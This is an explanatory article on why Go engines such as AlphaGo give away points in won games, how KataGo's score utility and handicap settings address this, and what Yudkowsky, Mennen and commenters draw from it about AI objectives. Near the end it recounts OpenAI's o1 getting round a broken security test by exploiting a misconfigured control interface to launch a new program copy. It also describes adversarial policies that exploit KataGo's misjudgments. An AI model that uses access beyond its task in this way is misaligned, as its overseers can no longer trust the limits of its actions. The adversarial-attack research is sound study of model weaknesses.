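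| playoutDoublingAdvantage | 0.0 | Fixed assumption about how much stronger KataGo is than its opponent |
| dynamicPlayoutDoublingAdvantageCapPerOppLead | 0.045 | Limits a similar assumption that KataGo makes by itself in handicap games |

KataGo has since reached version 1.18.1, which the 2026 release of KaTrain, a program for studying Go, includes. Later defaults may differ from these.

Moving the center back toward zero makes KataGo somewhat more cautious when it leads. At a lead of 20, the center of the dynamic curve is at 16, so KataGo is slightly past the steepest part. Ten more points would add about 0.10 to the utility, and ten fewer would subtract about 0.13. When KataGo is behind, the asymmetry reverses and favors risk. The incentive to take points is still close to what it was in the original formula. At a lead of 20, two more points are worth about 1.2 percentage points of win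 probability from the dynamic curve alone.

The defaults have changed. Posting as lightvector in *A new run of KataGo released*, Wu told a user around the end of 2019 that the static and dynamic weights were then 0.2 and 0.2, while training used 0.0 and 0.4. In all three versions the weights add up to 0.4. The user had chosen 0.2 and 0.5, and Wu replied that this put a lot of weight on the score compared with winning, but that he was not entirely sure what effect it would have. Neither this reply nor the configuration file includes a figure for how much any score setting weakens or strengthens the engine.

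Another default works against careful play in won games. The sample configuration cuts KataGo's search to 40% of its usual length once its win probability exceeds 95%, so that human opponents aren't kept waiting. If the playouts were independent, this would make the noise in its estimates about 1.6 times as large in the positions where moves are hardest to tell apart.

### Playing a weaker opponent

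The score utility rewards KataGo for keeping a lost game close, but a player who gives a large handicap starts behind and needs to win. Dynamic komi addresses this by moving the target score, while KataGo changes how it models the opponent.

KataGo version 1.3 introduced a setting called playoutDoublingAdvantage. According to the release notes, one side used more playouts than the other in some of KataGo's training games. The stronger side learned how to beat a weaker version of itself, while the weaker side learned to play safely and resist. The setting counts doublings, so a value of 1 makes KataGo play as if it had twice as many playouts as its opponent, and the maximum of 3 means eight times as many. Negative values make it play as the weaker side.

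As White in a handicap game, KataGo can then look for positions that a weaker player would find difficult, and its win probability no longer starts close to zero. The predicted mistakes are also more realistic, because they come from a real engine with less time to search rather than from semi-random moves. Human amateurs still make different mistakes from a weakened KataGo.

The dynamic version sets the value based on the handicap and komi. At the default of 0.045 doublings per point, KataGo assumes an advantage of at most 1.8 doublings, or about 3.5 times as many playouts, when its opponent starts 40 points ahead. The dynamic version applies only when KataGo is playing a game, so that users analyzing a position still get unbiased estimates. The fixed setting also affects analysis.

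According to the release notes, the feature would "hopefully" make KataGo much stronger in handicap games. *gtp_example.cfg* states more firmly that the dynamic version "greatly improves handicap strength", but neither source gives a win rate. SAI's smaller tests showed that crediting the engine with points can help it give a handicap, but KataGo's method is different enough that those results are only weak evidence of how well it works.

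### Evidence from matches and endgames

KataGo's results show that an engine can value points as well as wins and still play at the highest level. Wu matched it against ELF OpenGo, a strong engine from Facebook modeled on AlphaZero. KataGo won 239 of 400 games when both used 1,600 playouts per move, and 254 of 400 in one of two matches with equal time. But the engines differed in many other ways, so the matches don't show whether the score utility helped KataGo, hurt it, or made no difference.

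Wu also trained versions of KataGo with one component removed. Removing the parts of the training that teach the network to predict the final score and who will own each point lowered KataGo's rating by 190 Elo points. The full version reached that lower rating with about 40% less training. As in CGI, predicting the score made the network better at judging positions. These results don't show whether the search should also be rewarded for the score, because Wu reported no comparison with c set to zero.

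In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) compared KataGo with a program that solves certain endgames exactly. They began with 22 problems from a book on the mathematics of Go. In each, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play. They used modified versions of these problems to create two larger sets, one of 126 positions from perfectly played games and one of 371 positions from simplified versions of the hardest problem. With a strong network and 100 visits per move, KataGo found a correct move in 73.6% of the original problems and in more than 98% of the positions in each larger set.

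KataGo then played out the endgames against the solver. According to Husna (2024), in *Analyzing KataGo*, the thesis on which the paper is based, it won 109 of 120 games from the first of the larger sets and all 333 from the second. (The thesis says that KataGo used 100 visits per move in these games, and the paper says 500.)

These endgames are as close as possible, so any move that loses White a point also loses the game. KataGo's errors here are misjudgments rather than points given away because the lead is safe, and the win rate does not show how it would play with a 20-point lead.

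The paper also checks how often KataGo chooses a move with the best incentive, a measure from combinatorial game theory of how much a move improves a position. In some positions the solver can identify such a move, though other moves may lead to the same final result. With the strong network and 100 visits, KataGo found a move with the best result in 97.6% of these positions in the first set, but one with the best incentive in only 85%. In the second set, the figures were 100% and 73.8%. Husna and Müller concluded that KataGo seems to focus on finding any win instead of learning small differences between moves. But a move that reaches the best possible result loses no points if the player continues correctly, so it is not a slack move either, even if it lacks the best incentive.

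Husna describes one clear case in which KataGo, playing Black in a lost endgame, chose a move that let the solver win by 1.5 points instead of 0.5. KataGo gave up this point even though its score utility was presumably on, since Husna had left most of its settings at their defaults.

In another position, KataGo rated two losing moves highly. After a long search, it chose the one with the lower win probability but the higher utility. The score is the most likely reason for this choice, although KataGo also considers its uncertainty about each move. The example suggests that the score can determine which move KataGo plays, but since both moves lost, it does not show that the score caused KataGo to lose the game.

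The configuration file makes a direct test easy. Someone could run the same network from won positions, once with both score weights at zero and once at their defaults, and count the points and games each version loses. SAI's researchers did something similar on the 9 by 9 board, but neither Wu nor Husna and Müller did it for KataGo. The endgame tests also predate the transformer networks that KataGo adopted in 2026. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the game-analysis website AI Sensei, reports that the new networks misread complicated fights less often. The networks may therefore make fewer of the errors that Husna and Müller found, but fewer misreadings would not by themselves stop an engine from giving away points it doesn't need to win.

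## What the behavior is taken to show about AI objectives

Programmers treated point-losing play as a flaw to repair or live with. Some writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, have treated it as evidence about how powerful systems pursue simple objectives. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on alignment, used AlphaGo this way during its match against Lee Sedol. In 2024 he used a chess engine to argue that strong systems do not give things up, and readers offered AlphaGo's endgames as a counterexample.

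### The missing point lead

Professionals who analyzed the first two games against Lee thought that he was doing well at first and that AlphaGo took the lead only later. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins*, suspected that they had misread the board. He argued that AlphaGo's chance of beating a top professional is not strongly correlated with the territory a human can see, so AlphaGo had no reason to build a visible lead. The board could look balanced while Lee's chances steadily shrank.

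Yudkowsky presented this behavior as an example of two general problems. One is edge instantiation, in which the option that scores highest on a stated objective is an extreme one that looks strange to the people who wrote the objective. Yudkowsky's *Edge instantiation* describes an AI that is given the goal of producing smiles and fills all the space it can reach with tiny molecular smiley faces. The faces are tiny because the AI's score depends on how many there are and not on their size.

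The other problem is an unforeseen maximum, an option that the designers never considered and that scores higher on the objective than the one they had in mind. A companion article, *unforeseen maximum*, gives a semi-formal condition. The designers write an objective U, expecting it to serve what they value, V. The best option they can think of, a, scores well on both, but the AI finds another option, b, with U(b) > U(a) and V(b) much lower than V(a).

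Yudkowsky was right that AlphaGo's objective contained no term for points, but this doesn't fully explain why professionals might have missed its lead. On the curve that SAI's researchers used, a lead of zero gives a 50% win probability for any value of β, which measures how settled the lead is. On this model, AlphaGo could not have gone from an even game to a won one without gaining a lead in points. If the professionals saw no lead, they misjudged the position, and they could have made the same mistake with a program that maximized points.

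The objective matters more once the engine is ahead. With a lead of 3 points and a β of 0.1, the win probability is 57%. Suppose the engine can settle the position by giving up a point, which lowers the lead to 2 and raises β to 0.4. The win probability rises to 69%, so AlphaGo would make the trade, but an engine that maximized expected score would not. A series of such trades would keep the score closer than one would expect from the engine's chances of winning.

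Yudkowsky's claim about AlphaGo's first two games against Lee concerned positions before the endgame that professionals could not evaluate. In the self-play endgames that Redmond reviewed, he could count the points and knew who was winning. Evidence that AlphaGo wasted points at the end of a won game therefore does not support Yudkowsky's claim.

Slack moves also fit the two definitions poorly. An unforeseen maximum has to score higher on the objective than the expected option, but a slack move only ties with the move that keeps the points. And although the margin drifts to half a point, the search doesn't select for that extreme.

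Trading points for safety is a much better fit for the example in *Edge instantiation*, in which an agent's objective is worth 1 if a cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. The agent could fill the cauldron and stop, but it builds helpers that keep refilling it because this raises the probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99%. AlphaGo's objective has the same form, and an engine that is ahead does the same thing when it adds a stone to nearly safe territory. In both cases the extra precaution harms something the objective leaves out, the workshop floor in one case and the engine's own spare points in the other.

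Yudkowsky wrote most of his 2016 argument after AlphaGo's second win and weakened it after the loss in game 4. He conceded that AlphaGo's seemingly near-even games might come from a quirk of its Monte Carlo algorithm rather than from play too efficient for humans to follow. He thought AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs" and expected stronger engines to settle the question within a few years. Part of it has since been settled by KataGo, which plays far above human level with a search that rewards extra points. Superhuman play therefore does not require an engine to ignore the size of its lead.

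He also warned against interpreting the close-looking games as AlphaGo hiding its strength from Lee. AlphaGo had trained against itself and probably had no model of human players, so it could not have been doing this. He concluded that people who face a smarter opponent may not know they have lost until the end.

### Who got what they wanted

An objective mismatch is a gap between what a system maximizes and what its designers or users want from it. Whether AlphaGo and similar engines have one depends on whose goals the comparison uses.

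| Person | What they wanted | What they got | Main source of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | Wins | Wins, including four of five games against Lee | No gap |
| Reviewer of a finished game | The value of each move in points | Almost the same win probability for every move in a won position | Objective |
| Opponent or spectator | A natural endgame | Slack moves | Objective |
| User in a handicap game | A win from a lopsided position | Crude threats when behind, careless sequences when ahead | Estimates |

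The user in the last row wants exactly what the engine maximizes. The trouble is that the engine misjudges its chances.

Perfect estimates of win probability would fix some of these problems, but not those caused by the objective. An engine that knew its exact chance of beating its actual opponent after every move would stop playing crude threats against a professional, because it would know that they fail. When giving a handicap to an amateur, it would choose the positions that this amateur finds hardest. It would also lose no points to estimation noise. But if several moves all won for certain, it would still have no reason to choose the one that kept the most points, and a reviewer still couldn't infer the margin from its win probabilities. KataGo's score utility changes the objective, while its setting for weaker opponents changes the estimates.

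Alex Mennen's *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment* (2018) similarly separates what a Go program is trying to do from how well it does it, though people usually judge these programs only by how often they win. An aligned but incapable player is trying to win but still loses to moderately skilled opponents. A capable but misaligned player is very good at steering the game toward something other than a win. Someone could build one by using MCTS to reach positions rated highly by a network that rates positions more or less arbitrarily.

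Mennen thought this could happen to AlphaGo Zero on a small scale. If its network overrates some bad positions, the search will look for ways to reach them. He counted this as a failure of alignment, whereas the table above lists it under estimates. The label is debatable because, with crude threats for example, the search is skillfully finding the positions that its playouts misjudge most. In practice, more search can correct errors in the estimates, but it can't make an engine value points that its objective leaves out. Mennen noted that the search corrects such errors when it looks further ahead and finds that the later positions are worse than predicted.

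Mennen's larger subject was iterated distillation and amplification, a proposal for training AI in repeated cycles. In amplification, extra computing power and a human overseer improve the system's decisions. In distillation, a new model learns to imitate those improved decisions. AlphaGo Zero's training has a similar cycle, with search in place of amplification. The imitation step loses some capability and some alignment each time, but the method works because the search more than makes up for the loss. He concluded that distillation need not be perfect, as long as the next round of amplification can correct the alignment problems it causes.

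### Stockfish's pawns and AlphaGo's spare points

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (September 2024), Yudkowsky replied to the claim that superintelligent AI would leave Earth alone because the solar system has plenty of other resources. Leaving Earth its sunlight would mean giving up less than one part in two billion of the Sun's output. He argued that such a system would still not do this unless it cared about what lives on Earth.

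Yudkowsky used Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any human, to help explain why a powerful system would go after everything. Stockfish defends its pawns without anything like human passion, because keeping them follows from a general search for winning moves. He accepted that someone could build a version that gives away a pawn or two once it is sure of winning, but argued that it would be no simpler. On this view, training an AI to solve harder problems also trains it, by default, to pursue them more tenaciously.

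Two commenters doubted the claim about simplicity. One cited the slack moves in AlphaGo's games against itself. The other cited HexHex, a program that plays the board game Hex. HexHex maximizes its chance of winning and does not hurry to finish a game it has already won. Its developers tried penalizing long wins, but the penalty either had no effect or made the program play worse.

AlphaGo is a better counterexample than Hex because slack moves in Go give away points, whereas a slow win in Hex gives the opponent nothing. It also contradicts Yudkowsky's claim about simplicity, because the simplest objective in Go, maximizing win probability, produced the engines that gave away points. Programmers had to add dynamic komi or a score term to make them keep their lead.

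Unlike AlphaGo, Stockfish holds on to its surplus by default, because it rates an evaluation of +20 above +15 even though both positions are easily won. AlphaGo maximizes its probability of winning, which cannot exceed 100%. Another commenter described an extra rule that would make Stockfish give up a pawn for nothing whenever its evaluation was above +20 and would stay above +15 afterward. Whether a strong engine keeps its surplus by default therefore depends on what its search maximizes, and not on the strength of the search alone.

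A forum thread titled *Leela and the curse of not finishing a won match cleanly* discusses Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine modeled on AlphaZero. One participant pointed out that if a win in 100 moves scored 1 point and a win in 90 moves scored 1.1, Leela would learn to give checkmate sooner. *Road to Perfection* (Haque et al., 2021) reports that Leela's developers added a network output, absent from AlphaZero, that predicts how many moves remain in the game. An engine can use this prediction to tell a quick win from a slow one.

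### The engine that passed too early

The commenter who mentioned HexHex also cited an attack on KataGo. By this account, KataGo passes when it is far ahead because it rates passing about as highly as playing on. The attacker then passes too, which ends the game, and wins through a quirk of the scoring rules. If this were right, KataGo would have lost because it was indifferent between moves it rated as winning.

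Wang, Gleave and colleagues give a different explanation in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), the paper that introduced the attack. They trained a program specifically to beat KataGo. The program secures one corner of the board and leaves scattered stones in the area that KataGo evaluates as its own. Under the rules they used, KataGo gets no points for that area until it captures the stones. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, its network gave it a win probability above 99.5% and predicted that it would win by about 134 points on average, when it was one move away from losing by about 86.

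KataGo had not won these games, so it was not choosing between winning moves. Passing would have been reasonable if its estimate had been right. It also took its moves directly from the network, without search, so it never compared the win probabilities after a pass and after another move. When KataGo searched with 8 visits per move, the attack's success rate fell to 15%. A version of the attack that used more compute to simulate KataGo's own search won 88% of games at 8 visits but 8% at 16.

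The scoring rules matter less than the commenter suggested. Human players would probably agree that the scattered stones were dead and award the game to KataGo. But Wang and colleagues had turned off the features that make KataGo pass as a human would, and it had trained under these rules at least as often as any others. They suspected that its network failed because the positions were so unlike those in its self-play games. When they prohibited KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, the attacker lost all 1,600 test games.

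Wang and colleagues then trained a second attacker against this protected version. This attacker leads KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones and then captures the whole group. KataGo's estimated chance of winning is typically above 99% for most of the game, and often doesn't reflect the danger until one move before the capture. Search helped less against this attacker, which won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move and 72% of 50 games when it used ten million. Mennen is right that search corrects misjudged positions in principle, but the correction can be too slow to matter in practice.

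Yudkowsky had also argued in 2016 that when a human thinks AlphaGo has made a mistake, the human should be presumed wrong. After game 4 he still believed this of chess engines but no longer of AlphaGo, and the ring attack supports his change of view. A Go expert who co-wrote the paper learned the method from the attacker's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90% of the time without computer help. He even won after giving it nine handicap stones.

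### Indifference and restraint

AlphaGo's slack moves are an exception to what Yudkowsky wrote about Stockfish, but they do not show that the engine plays below full strength. It gives up only points that cannot change the result, and it still contests any point that could. An engine that trades points for safety looks generous while pursuing its goal as hard as it can.

Commenters raised a similar question about Stockfish. One reader linked to games in which he had taken five or six of its pawns, and argued that a player who wants pawns rather than a win can easily get them. Others replied that he had lost pawns too, finishing one game with three to Stockfish's two, and that Stockfish will let an opponent chase pawns if this makes its own win more certain. A player who values pawns for their own sake does gain something from such a game, but the gain depends on Stockfish not needing those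 pawns to win, and it lasts only until the game ends.

Yudkowsky's essay also used OpenAI's o1 model as an example of tenacity. In a security test, o1 had to obtain a secret by breaking into a program, but the program had failed to start. o1 found a misconfigured control interface, started a new copy of the program and had that copy print the secret. Since o1 had not yet succeeded, the closest comparison in Go is an engine in a close or losing game, where every point may matter. Slack moves appear when success is almost certain, so they are weak evidence about how a system behaves while success is still in doubt.

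The argument that a superintelligence would take everything also assumes that its objective never saturates, so more resources always improve the score at least slightly. Yudkowsky argued that training is likely to produce a messy objective with many parts, and that one unbounded part is enough to keep the whole objective from saturating. In KataGo, for example, even a very small reward for points is enough to decide between moves that all win.

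A small term in the objective can also favor generosity. Another commenter cited an argument by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that superintelligences might care a little about what happens to humans. An engine with a slight preference for leaving its opponent a point would do so whenever the point made no other difference. A system with an unbounded objective would spare Earth only if its preference for doing so outweighed the value of what it could do with the extra sunlight. Go engines provide no evidence about the relative weights.

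Yudkowsky's remaining argument concerns satisficing, which means accepting any option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. He argued that a satisficing AI would be unstable, because building another AI that maximizes is one way to get a good enough result. AlphaGo cannot test this. It maximizes a bounded quantity, so it still prefers a 99.99% chance of winning to a 99.9% chance, whereas a satisficer with a threshold of 99% would accept either. It also cannot build a successor or change its own code. The commenter who described the pawn-giving Stockfish also said that the extra rule would remain in place only because Stockfish has no strong means of improving itself.
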